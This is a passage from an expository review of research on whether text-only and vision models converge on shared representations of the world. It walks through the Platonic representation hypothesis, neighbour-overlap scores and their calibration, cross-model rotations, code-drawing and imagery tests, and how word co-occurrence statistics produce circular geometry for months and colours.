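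Finding the right word among the nearest 100 is a lenient test, though. Li and colleagues describe those 100 words as roughly a coarse class of meanings, and at most one concept in five had the right word among its nearest ten. For photographs of one kind of palm tree, the nearest 100 words include "oil palm" and "coconut palm" but also "palaces", "palisades" and "palmtop". Words with the same first letters probably turned up together because language models read many words in pieces.

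### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) generalizes from results like these to propose that neural networks with different training data and goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. On this view, images and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same things, and a sufficiently good model of either would have to represent those things.

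"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect larger models to converge. Far fewer representations are good for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. In that world, a learner that judges similarity by which things occur together would learn the same similarities from the pictures as from the descriptions.

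Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions don't correspond in this way. They doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, which is the pattern in people born blind. When one signal contains less information than the other, they expect the models to match only up to the information the signals share.

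To compare language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues mainly used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. More detailed captions also improved the match in a test on another set of images. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

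They suggest that brains face the same problem as the models and may reach a similar solution. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and found broad support for this idea, although the studies disagree about whether larger models match the brain better.

### Counting shared neighbours

The score of 0.16 is a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, one finds the k items closest to it in model A, N_A(i), and the k items closest to it in model B, N_B(i). The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all n items:

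s = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With invented data for five fruits and k = 2, it works like this:

| Fruit | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | banana, lime | lime, cherry | 1 |
| lime | lemon, banana | lemon, cherry | 1 |
| banana | lemon, lime | cherry, plum | 0 |
| plum | cherry, lime | cherry, banana | 1 |
| cherry | plum, lemon | plum, lemon | 2 |

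The models share 5 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.5. Two unrelated models would also score 0.5 on average, because for each fruit, each model picks two of the other four. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1). Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 items, for which chance is about 0.0098. Their score of 0.16 is about sixteen times chance but still far from full agreement.

The score depends only on which k items are nearest to each item. It doesn't measure whether two models place those neighbours at the same distances, or how they arrange the other items.

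### A larger collection

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. Two models will then match on that neighbour even if they represent the similarities between cars quite differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries and enlarging the pool of possible neighbours. It used DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or text, and OpenLlama, a text-only model.

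| Pool | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 | Chance at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million web pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

As the pool grew, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models' neighbours differed. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose. Most of the matches that remained in the larger pools were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

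A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at any level of detail, so an overlap of under 1% is evidence of some common structure but not of one representation. The large pool isn't simply too hard a test, because two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in pools of 1 million and 15 million.

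Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLlama stayed stable when the researchers kept the neighbourhood at the nearest 1% of the pool, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest pool. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%, so it too measured agreement at this coarse level.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether stronger language models still match vision models better, using 55 language models, including recent ones, and the original 1,024 pairs. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend line fitted to the older ones, and their match with DINOv2 levelled off. The line predicted the newer models' match with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average. The trend partly continued when strength was measured by how well models predict text or by a common-sense test, though newer models are close to the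 maximum on such tests. With a pool of 1 million, the trend disappeared when they compared the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) and returned when they compared the nearest 1%.

Some of the mismatch comes from how similarity is scored. A picture can have many good captions, and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added extra captions for each image, or extra images for each caption, the score fell even though they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They attribute the drop to the measure rather than to a difference between the models.

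### Longer captions

A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so a language model that reads it may lack the information to match a vision model's representation. Koepke and colleagues tested this on photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, with captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions improved the match, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, when the match was still well below that between two vision models.

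The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. Measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which mostly reflects the few directions in which the embeddings vary most, the similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models. Measured by RSA, which ranks every pair of photographs, it was 51–58%. With only the three directions of greatest variation, RSA between vision and language was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the others, although those directions contained consistent information within each model.

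Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. One of their results complicates this conclusion. Within a single class, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, a higher percentage than for all photographs together. Given a long caption for each photograph, a language model seems to capture reasonably well which pictures of the same kind of thing are alike.

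With 1,000 classes, about 99.9% of pairs are photographs of different kinds of things, so the low overall figure must come mainly from those. When the researchers averaged each class into one point and compared the points, the match was 0.79, against at least 0.94 between vision models. So the models agree fairly well about how lemons in general relate to tennis balls in general, but less about whether a particular lemon is closer to a particular tennis ball or a particular lime.

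### Scores calibrated against chance

Koepke and colleagues changed the size of the collection. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined how much of the agreement in the original collection was real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that larger models can score higher on agreement for reasons unrelated to what they represent.

One reason is the length of the embeddings. When embeddings have many more dimensions than there are items to compare, measures such as CKA give clearly positive scores even for random data. In the test with Wikipedia images, some embeddings had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. The other reason is the usual search for the best layers, which favours deep models even more when it covers both models at once. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

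Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each image gets the wrong one, compute the score again in exactly the same way, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, and the maximum score is 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If shuffled data often reach a score of 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07 after correcting for chance. If they often reach only 0.02, a raw score of 0.14 becomes 0.12, so the lower raw score is better evidence of convergence.

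After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85, because that score's chance level doesn't depend on the length of the embeddings. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models match on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They propose that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

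Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods are not very local, since Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours among the same 1,024 pairs, or about 1%. The two results are compatible, because agreement about which items belong to the nearest 1% is above chance, while agreement within that 1% is weak.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such studies seem to conflict because they apply tests of different strictness to the same models. They attribute the collapse in the large pool at least partly to the change of scale, since a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a denser collection. In their data, this change lowers the score most for models that learned from different kinds of data. When they enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the median score for pairs of one vision model and one language model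 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or to about a tenth. The rates of decline they report imply that two vision models would keep about 40% of their score, and that two copies of one language model, trained from different random starting values, would keep nearly all of it.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that calibration has ruled out convergence in overall arrangement. In one family of language models, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. But when they compared layers chosen in advance instead of searching for the best ones, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. A different way of normalising the embeddings reversed the trend in one family, even for the neighbour score. Two of the four families had only three sizes, so their trends could easily be due to chance. Whether larger models converge in their overall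 arrangement is still an open question, and any result that depends on one method of analysis is weak evidence.

### Whether vision moves towards language

If language and vision models are converging, each kind might be moving towards the other, or only one might be moving. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that other kinds of model are moving towards language models. For each picture and its caption, they find the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then look up the nearest neighbours of each of those in the vision model. The score is the share of pairs for which the second step can lead back to the starting pair. They then repeat the procedure with the vision model first, which can give a different score.

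Across 22 vision models and 29 language models, the round trip succeeded 57.7% of the time when it began in the language model and 56.6% when it began in the vision model. Starting in the language model had the higher success rate for 83% of the model pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision models converge towards the structure of language.

The difference is about one percentage point, and it has a simpler explanation. Language models pack their embeddings closer together than most vision models do, and Zhang and colleagues' own simulations produce the same asymmetry from differences in packing alone. Their account also implies that models get closer to language as they improve, but the asymmetry did not depend on model size. Comparing finished models can show that language models pack their embeddings more tightly, but not that vision models are becoming more like them.

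In a small experiment, Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, extended the comparison to learning through action. They trained an agent in a simple simulated grid world to follow instructions such as "go to the green ball". The agent learned its embeddings of the instructions only from the actions they called for, yet each instruction's neighbours largely matched those in language models such as Llama (0.70 to 0.73 on a score of up to 1). The experiment used only 108 instructions, which combined six phrasings, covering three tasks, with three objects and six colours. Any system that can tell the instructions apart could produce similar groups, so the result is weak evidence about richer concepts.

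### A rotation that changes what a model reports

All these studies compare how models represent their inputs. In November 2026 Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how the internal states of language and vision models affect their outputs. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that other researchers had published that July. For a chosen layer and a word t, it finds the change to the model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The change is a vector:

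v_t = Jᵀ u_t

Here u_t is the vector the model uses at its output to score the word t, and J describes how, on average, a small change at the chosen layer alters the final layer. Every word gets such a vector, so the arrangement of these vectors can be compared between models.

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation from the arrangement in one model to the arrangement in another, much as Li and colleagues had done with embeddings. In one test, they linked language models, including the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, using a rotation fitted on 1,446 words that did not include the objects in the test. They then took Llama's vector for "elephant" minus its vector for "dog", rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a photograph of a dog, which led Qwen3-VL to report an elephant.

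When they showed Qwen3-VL two dogs side by side and added the vector only to the left half, the model changed its answer for the left half but still reported a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, one of which had trained on images, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% without the added vector. A rotation fitted on wrongly matched words had no effect.

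Part of the effect is that the vector makes the model more likely to output the new object's name. Qwen3-VL still named that object 38% of the time on photographs of unrelated objects, and 26% of the time on a blank grey image. But the vector also changed answers about visual attributes. When the questions named no object, the answers fitted the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the vector.

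A rotation fitted on some words also worked for others, which is good evidence that the two models' output-directed vectors are arranged similarly. This is not evidence that Llama knows what elephants look like, because Llama supplied a direction that amounts to "elephant rather than dog", and Qwen3-VL, which had been trained on images of elephants, supplied the visual details.

### How independent the models were

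Agreement between two models is evidence that both reflect the same world only if neither learned from the other's kind of data. Qwen3-VL is a poor test because its developers trained it on images paired with text, and the vectors Murphy and Brostow took from it correspond to words. When they instead compared its ordinary responses to images with the language models' embeddings, they detected no similarity.

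They therefore repeated the experiment with 19 vision models that had learned only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, without any text. Rotated vectors from language models also worked here, multiplying the odds of the target class by about 20, and all 437 pairs of models showed an effect in both directions. On a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the vision model's own vector for the class, and 20% as large in the other direction. About two-thirds of the effect also raised related classes, so a vector for "lemon" may mostly push the model towards fruit.

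These models had not read any words, but the 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and people decided which photographs belong in each class. Merullo and colleagues rightly count such labels as a weak form of language training, because a model that has learned to treat all lemons as equivalent, whatever their colour or setting, has learned something from English.

Murphy and Brostow also tried DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions. The rotation method found no convincing match, and a version of the network with randomised layers did better. CLIP, which learned from captions, lost its match once they removed what its text half could account for. They suggest that the match appears only when a model has an output trained on meaningful categories. DINOv2 has no such output, so they had to add one. DINOv2's embeddings do share coarse neighbourhoods with those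 of text-only models, so the method may have failed because it needs words at the output rather than because the models lack common structure.

Still, the closest agreement in these studies tends to occur where language entered the vision model's training. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, the vision model trained without any labels was the worst at passing on exact categories. In Li and colleagues' experiment, vision models that had learned from labels beat those that had learned to fill in missing parts of images. Huh and colleagues found the best match with CLIP. We would expect this pattern if part of the "shared reality" is people's habit of sorting things into named kinds.

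Language and vision models are not fully independent even when they share no training data, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and put both on the same internet. For this reason, Koepke and colleagues find it unsurprising that the models agree about broad categories. The captions in the test data add another link, as they did in the brain studies.

### What "shared structure" means for a visual concept

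A vision model might reasonably place a photograph of an unripe, green lemon beside a lime. A language model given the caption "an unripe lemon" might place it beside other lemons, because people write about them in the same way. Both models would still place it near other citrus fruit and food, and far from buses. Neither placement is wrong, because there is more than one good answer to the question of which pictures are most alike.

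This fits the limits that Huh and colleagues set for their own hypothesis better than it fits the popular version, in which it eventually won't matter whether a model learns from words or images. Koepke and colleagues borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every species lives in its own perceptual world. In their view, text and images give rise to overlapping worlds. A text-only model and a vision model would then give lemons the same place among kinds of things, but would only partly share the arrangement that depends on how particular lemons look.

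The same limit affects the octopus with a camera, which Ramidi and Scharp expect to match its words to images only by comparing how the words and the images are arranged. Researchers have matched images to words this way without any paired examples, but according to Koepke and colleagues they used restricted sets, such as one with 100 categories, and the method does not scale to realistic data. With many thousands of similar things, the two arrangements would have to agree on fine distinctions, and they differ on those.

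A few examples would help a great deal, as with the circle of twelve hues. Huh and colleagues compare this to the old question of whether a person born blind who gains sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They expect that the person couldn't at first, but would soon learn to connect the new sights with shapes known by touch. Children born blind who gained sight did learn this quickly. Li and colleagues' rotation did something similar for a language model. Once fitted on some concepts, it brought most of the others to the right region of the vocabulary.

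## Whether text-only models can use what they encode about appearance

Most experiments so far show that researchers can find visual structure inside a language model, but not that the model uses it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it.

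Success at a new visual task can be evidence that a model uses visual structure, if it can't have copied the answer from its training text. Evidence can also come from an intervention, in which researchers alter the structure and the model's behaviour changes. For example, Murphy and Brostow's rotated vector led a vision-language model to report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. An intervention is stronger evidence than success at a task, because the model may have reached the answer another way, for instance by doing arithmetic on coordinates.

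### Drawing by writing code

A text-only model can't output a picture, but it can write a program that draws one. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4 to draw shapes, objects and whole scenes in four programming languages. To score a drawing, they used CLIP to compare it with many captions and recorded how high the correct caption ranked. The models did best on shapes and worst on scenes. They could draw a row of bicycles and a birthday cake shaped like a car, but their drawings lacked texture and exact shapes, and often got wrong how objects touch. All the models had trouble drawing digits.

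The researchers then reversed the task. People drew objects and scenes in a program that recorded their steps as code, and the models had to pick which of five concepts the code depicted. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The newer GPT-3.5 reached 38% on scenes, but every other score, including both of GPT-4's, was between 14% and 23%. Models often failed to recognise things they could draw well, especially when a person had drawn them in an unusual way, so they may have relied on standard ways of drawing them.

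The models could also improve their own drawings. The researchers repeatedly told a model that its code did not accurately represent the concept and asked how it could do better, without saying what was wrong. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. As a control, the researchers took the best of 20 separate attempts, which improved the drawings less. A model can therefore use more of what it encodes about appearance than its first drawing shows.

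Finally, Sharma and colleagues blended about 80,000 of the drawings into 1.3 million images and used them to train a vision model without labels. They then trained one extra layer to sort real photographs into 1,000 classes.

| What the vision model learned from | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random parameters) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| The language models' drawings | 36.2% |
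| Images from thousands of programs written by people | 44.8% |
| Those images and the drawings | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

The vision model learned something useful about photographs from the drawings, although they added little to the images from programs written by people. GPT-4 may not count as a text-only model, but leaving out its drawings lowered the accuracy only to 33.6% for drawings alone and 45.8% for drawings combined with those images.

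A language model may draw badly because it can't arrange a picture or because it can't write the code for one. Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, tested these abilities separately in eight models trained only on text and code, with 8 to 34 billion parameters. The models drew on a grid of 24 by 24 squares using six simple commands. In the control task, the prompt gave the position, size and colour of every shape, and the models' median score was perfect. In the main task, the prompt only named what to draw, and two vision-language models rated the results from 0 to 5. The best model, GLM-4 32B, averaged 3.57 from the stricter judge and 4.33 from the other, while the worst, CodeLlama 34B, averaged 1.75 and 2.87. So these models differ in how well they compose a picture, not just in how well they write code.

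Everyday objects were among the hardest things to draw, scoring 1.97 from the stricter judge, perhaps because the grid was too coarse to show the details that make an object recognisable. Scores rose by 0.37 on average when the models drew in SVG, a common format for web graphics. Nedungadi and colleagues suspect the models had seen many SVG drawings as code. The same doubt applies to the drawings Sharma and colleagues collected, since the web also has plenty of code in those programming languages.

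Nedungadi and colleagues also looked for signs that the models plan a picture before drawing it. A regression on a model's internal states, taken before it had written any code, could predict roughly which parts of the grid it would fill, and did so better than a regression on the words of the prompt. For two of the larger models, the researchers split each model's usual layout into the part shared with the other seven models and the part that was its own. The regression could predict only the shared part. The internal states therefore reflect the layout that models generally produce for a prompt such as "a house on a hill", not the particular picture the model is about to draw.

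To test whether the models use what they encode, Nedungadi and colleagues cut off the same two models' programs after the first drawing command, added the model's own next command, and let the model continue. In another version, they changed the added command's coordinates so that the shape landed where the original drawing had nothing. GLM-4 32B went on drawing 43.8% of the time after the original command and 84.6% of the time after the moved one, while Gemma 2 27B did so 2.5% and 41.2% of the time. The models evidently respond to where things are on the grid. The researchers conclude that the models build a picture step by step instead of carrying out a fixed plan. But they had also predicted that a model with a plan would treat a misplaced shape as an error to correct, and the extra drawing might be such a correction. Because they changed the code and not the internal states, the experiment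 can't show whether the layout found by the regression affects the drawing.

### Imagining shapes from words

In one puzzle, people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, attach a capital J to the bottom, and say what the result looks like (an umbrella). Psychologists introduced such puzzles in 1989, and many thought that people could solve them only by forming a mental picture. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 puzzles of this kind, 48 of them new, to 100 people and a range of models, and scored the answers out of 5.

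| Participant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did better than people, but they had trained on images, so their scores don't show what a model can learn from text alone. Qwen3, trained only on text, scored lowest of all the models. Its image-trained relative Qwen3 VL did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No model with openly available parameters reached the human average. GPT-5 did much better when it reasoned more, so the text-only models may have done badly because they reason less well rather than because they weren't trained on images.

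A high score on an imagery task would not show that a model forms pictures. People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, do almost as well as others on many of these tasks, and they tend to say that they use words. The model o3 did no better when it was made to generate a picture at each step.

### Asking a model to imagine seeing

A model may also use more of what it has learned if the prompt asks it to. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models captions and asked them to imagine seeing, or hearing, what each caption described. The model wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal states over that text to get an embedding. They then used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare these embeddings with those of a vision model, DINOv2, and an audio model.

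Asking the largest Qwen3 model to imagine seeing what a caption describes raised its match with the vision model and lowered its match with the audio model, compared with a prompt that had no such request. Asking it to imagine hearing did the opposite. The gain comes from what the model writes, because the request to see lowered the match with the vision model when the researchers took the embedding before the model had written anything. One caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. Without the request, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included one about a species of lizard. When asked to imagine seeing it, the model described the ingredients, and the neighbours were other foods.

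Visual words alone do not produce the effect, since adding ten random ones to each caption lowered the match. Rewriting the model's text without its sensory words also lowered it. Asking the model to "describe" what something looks like worked better than asking it to "imagine" it. The request can also make the match worse, as it did when the model was given a caption about the flag of a Czech village and wrote about whether the village's name was misspelled.

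These results are evidence that the model uses what it learned about appearance, because it needs that knowledge to add fitting details. The benefit on an actual task was small. When Wang and colleagues had a text-only model answer yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

### Which text prepares a model for pictures

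Text-only training may also leave a model with knowledge that it can't use until it learns to process images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested this by training language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and then giving each the same training on images. In the main comparisons, the models were all the same size (3 billion parameters) and were trained on the same amount of text (30 billion tokens), so any difference in how well they answered questions about images should come from the kind of text.

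Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, helped more and more until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Text that describes the visible world helped a little at first, but adding more soon made no difference. The best mixture in a search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, and gave an average of 32.7% on the image tests. With the share of reasoning unchanged, cutting the descriptions to 5% gave 31.9%, and raising them to 30% gave 31.6%. These differences are small and all come from one random seed, so some could be due to chance.

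They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on more reasoning text scored 38.6% on the image tests, against 37.3% for the model trained on a mixture chosen for language tasks. The first model was also better at predicting text, so it may have done better on images because it was a better language model.

Some of what a model gains from text is skill at guessing. When Han and colleagues first trained the better model on questions about images without showing it the images, its final score rose to 39.6%. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the vision model and on the image training. Removing the training examples that exercised recognition lowered scores most on general questions about pictures and on reading text in them. So reading about lemons may help a model reason about a picture of one, but its ability to recognise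 the lemon seems to come mostly from images.

### Structure that a model encodes but does not use

Lepori and colleagues tested for inert representations using a structure the models could not have seen in training. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a grid or a line and showed the models a long random walk between neighbouring words. The models' embeddings of the words came to resemble the hidden arrangement, with neighbours close together.

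The researchers then gave examples of a rule such as "go two steps down" and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Four openly available models mostly failed. Their best results, on the smaller grid, were about 40%, but guessing a neighbour would score about 33% for a one-step rule. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule but not use the map they had formed. Larger models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids.

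*A failure of Imagination* (October 2026) tested models on a task that is much easier with a picture. Each item is a program that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in random order, and the model has to count each kind. The researchers compared two text-only models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral NeMo, with the vision-language models that their developers had built from them. The vision-language models did far better when they saw the drawing than when they read the code, and with the code they did no better than their text-only counterparts. Step-by-step reasoning helped the largest model count the shapes in total, which it could do by following lines that form closed loops. It did not help the model tell rectangles from trapeziums, which requires some idea of the angles.

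Both kinds of model encoded some visual structure. Simple classifiers could estimate the number of rectangles from the models' internal states as the models read the code, and did so better than classifiers trained on a network with random parameters. Training on images did not make this information any clearer.

This failure probably isn't because words and images are unrelated inside vision-language models. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took the internal state that Gemma 3, a vision-language model, produces for a word such as "Jupiter", then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image produced a similar state. When they did this for animals at the model's first layer, GPT-5 recognised the animal in more than half of the images if told that the image showed an animal. Gemma 3 therefore represents words and pictures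 in partly compatible ways, though the experiment doesn't test whether it uses this compatibility when it reads.

The shape-counting study also tried to teach a vision-language model to use such a connection, by a method called self-distillation. One copy of the model saw the drawing and stayed fixed. A second copy read only the code and learned to reproduce the first copy's internal states. If h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ just before the model would answer, scaled to length 1, training reduced

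Σ |h_ℓ(code) − h_ℓ(drawing)|²

where the sum runs over the layers. The model received no counts and no instruction to count, yet it became much better at counting shapes from code. It had trained on drawings with up to four shapes, and the gains extended to drawings with up to eight. They were modest when the prompt already contained worked examples.

These results suggest that text-only models leave some of the structure they encode unused, and that the usual way of adding images doesn't fix the problem. But they don't show that text-only models use none of what they have learned about appearance. Lepori and colleagues' models formed their grids within a single prompt, whereas a model learns about lemons over billions of words, and its training rewards it for using what it learns to predict the next word. The shape-counting study used only one artificial task, and estimating angles from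 coordinates has little in common with knowing that lemons are yellow.

### Removing a direction from the internal states

A study from November 2026 found that training on images does change how some models process text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found the direction v, of length 1, that separates a model's average internal state for text from its average state for images. While the model answered questions in words, they removed that direction from each internal state h:

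h ← h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, removing this direction cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following navigation instructions but raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. Removing random directions never had a comparable effect, so the model depends on something specific to this direction.

As a control, the researchers removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, and its score on the directions task fell by only 2 points. They conclude that Chameleon's dependence on the direction came largely from training on images. The comparison is informative only if both models use that direction for similar purposes, which isn't guaranteed if they were trained separately.

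In the text-only Qwen models, the intervention hurt tasks that invite people to picture a scene 18.5 to about 34 points more than it hurt tasks that follow formal rules. So these models had learned from text alone a structure that they use to reason about described scenes, and training on images strengthened it. This is consistent with the shape-counting study, because a model can depend on a structure that is still too weak for counting shapes from coordinates.

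But these tasks require little knowledge of appearance. For the Qwen vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect mainly on questions whose text states each object's colour. A model can keep track of which object is yellow without representing yellow as close to orange.

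## How word statistics can carry the structure of the visible world

Several models trained only on text arrange colour words in something like the colour circle. Part of the explanation may simply be how often particular words appear near each other. Researchers have recently worked out how these frequencies can produce circles, curves and maps inside a model, but they have tested the idea mainly on words for times and places.

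### From counts to positions

Suppose we go through a large collection of text and count how often each pair of words occurs within a few words of each other. Common words occur near everything, so the counts need correcting. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of the words separately. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The corrected entry in the table is

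M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry of 0 means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If "lemon" and "squeeze" occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their entry is 1. If they occur together a third as often as chance predicts, it is −1.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier proof that simple algorithms for learning word vectors, such as word2vec, approximately factor the table. In other words, they look for vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries:

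w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij

A table of word statistics with a row and a column for each of 25,000 words has 625 million entries. Vectors with a few hundred numbers can't reproduce them all, so the algorithm keeps the patterns that account for most of the table.

### Four hues on a ring

A small example with invented numbers shows how a table of counts can become a shape. Each count depends only on how many steps apart two hues are on a ring that runs from red to yellow, green, blue and back to red.

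| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| green | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

To factor the table, we look for its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list v with one number per hue that the table multiplies by a constant λ, the eigenvalue, without otherwise changing it:

Σ_j M_ij v_j = λ v_i

If a matrix's entries depend only on the distance between items around a ring, its eigenvectors are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the ring. A matrix for four hues has four such eigenvectors.

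| Eigenvector | red | yellow | green | blue | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One wave, highest at red | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two waves | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| One wave, highest at yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

For the wave that is highest at red, the table's first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 2, which is twice the wave's value at red.

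Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate. We scale the eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 give only zeros and can be ignored. The other two put red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1), which are the corners of a square in the order of the ring. The dot products match the table exactly, for example −1 for red and green. The two eigenvalues are equal because the rule treats every hue alike, so a wave that starts at yellow fits as well as one that starts at red. With twelve evenly spaced hues, the same pair of waves would place them on a circle.

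### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues prove the general version. If words are evenly spaced on a ring, and how often two of them occur together depends only on the distance between them, every leading direction of their vectors is a wave. The size of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. For months and years in Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential, and the size of the nth wave on a ring is then

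a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades, measured in half-rings. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first, and the third about a third. The first pair of waves makes the circle, and the smaller ones bend it into further dimensions.

To test this, the researchers built word vectors from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and examined Gemma 2, a text-only Google model with 2 billion parameters. The months formed a circle in both. In the word vectors, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so they left it out when they calculated the directions. Gemma 2 could use context to distinguish the month from the verb.

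The theory predicts an open curve for years, since they don't form a ring. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years break the rule. The researchers also tested the theory on a map of the 48 contiguous US states. The leading directions varied slowly across the country, as predicted. The evidence for states is weaker, because the researchers chose two of the model's settings by eye and judged the agreement from maps. They also dropped Gemma 2's largest direction for states, which mainly picked out names made of two tokens, such as "West Virginia".

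The theorem covers simple word vectors, not language models, which also use word order and context. Its predictions also match Gemma 2, but this is an observation that the theorem doesn't prove. Karkada and colleagues point to other work in which models learn simple word-pair statistics before more complicated ones, which would explain why the same shapes appear in language models.

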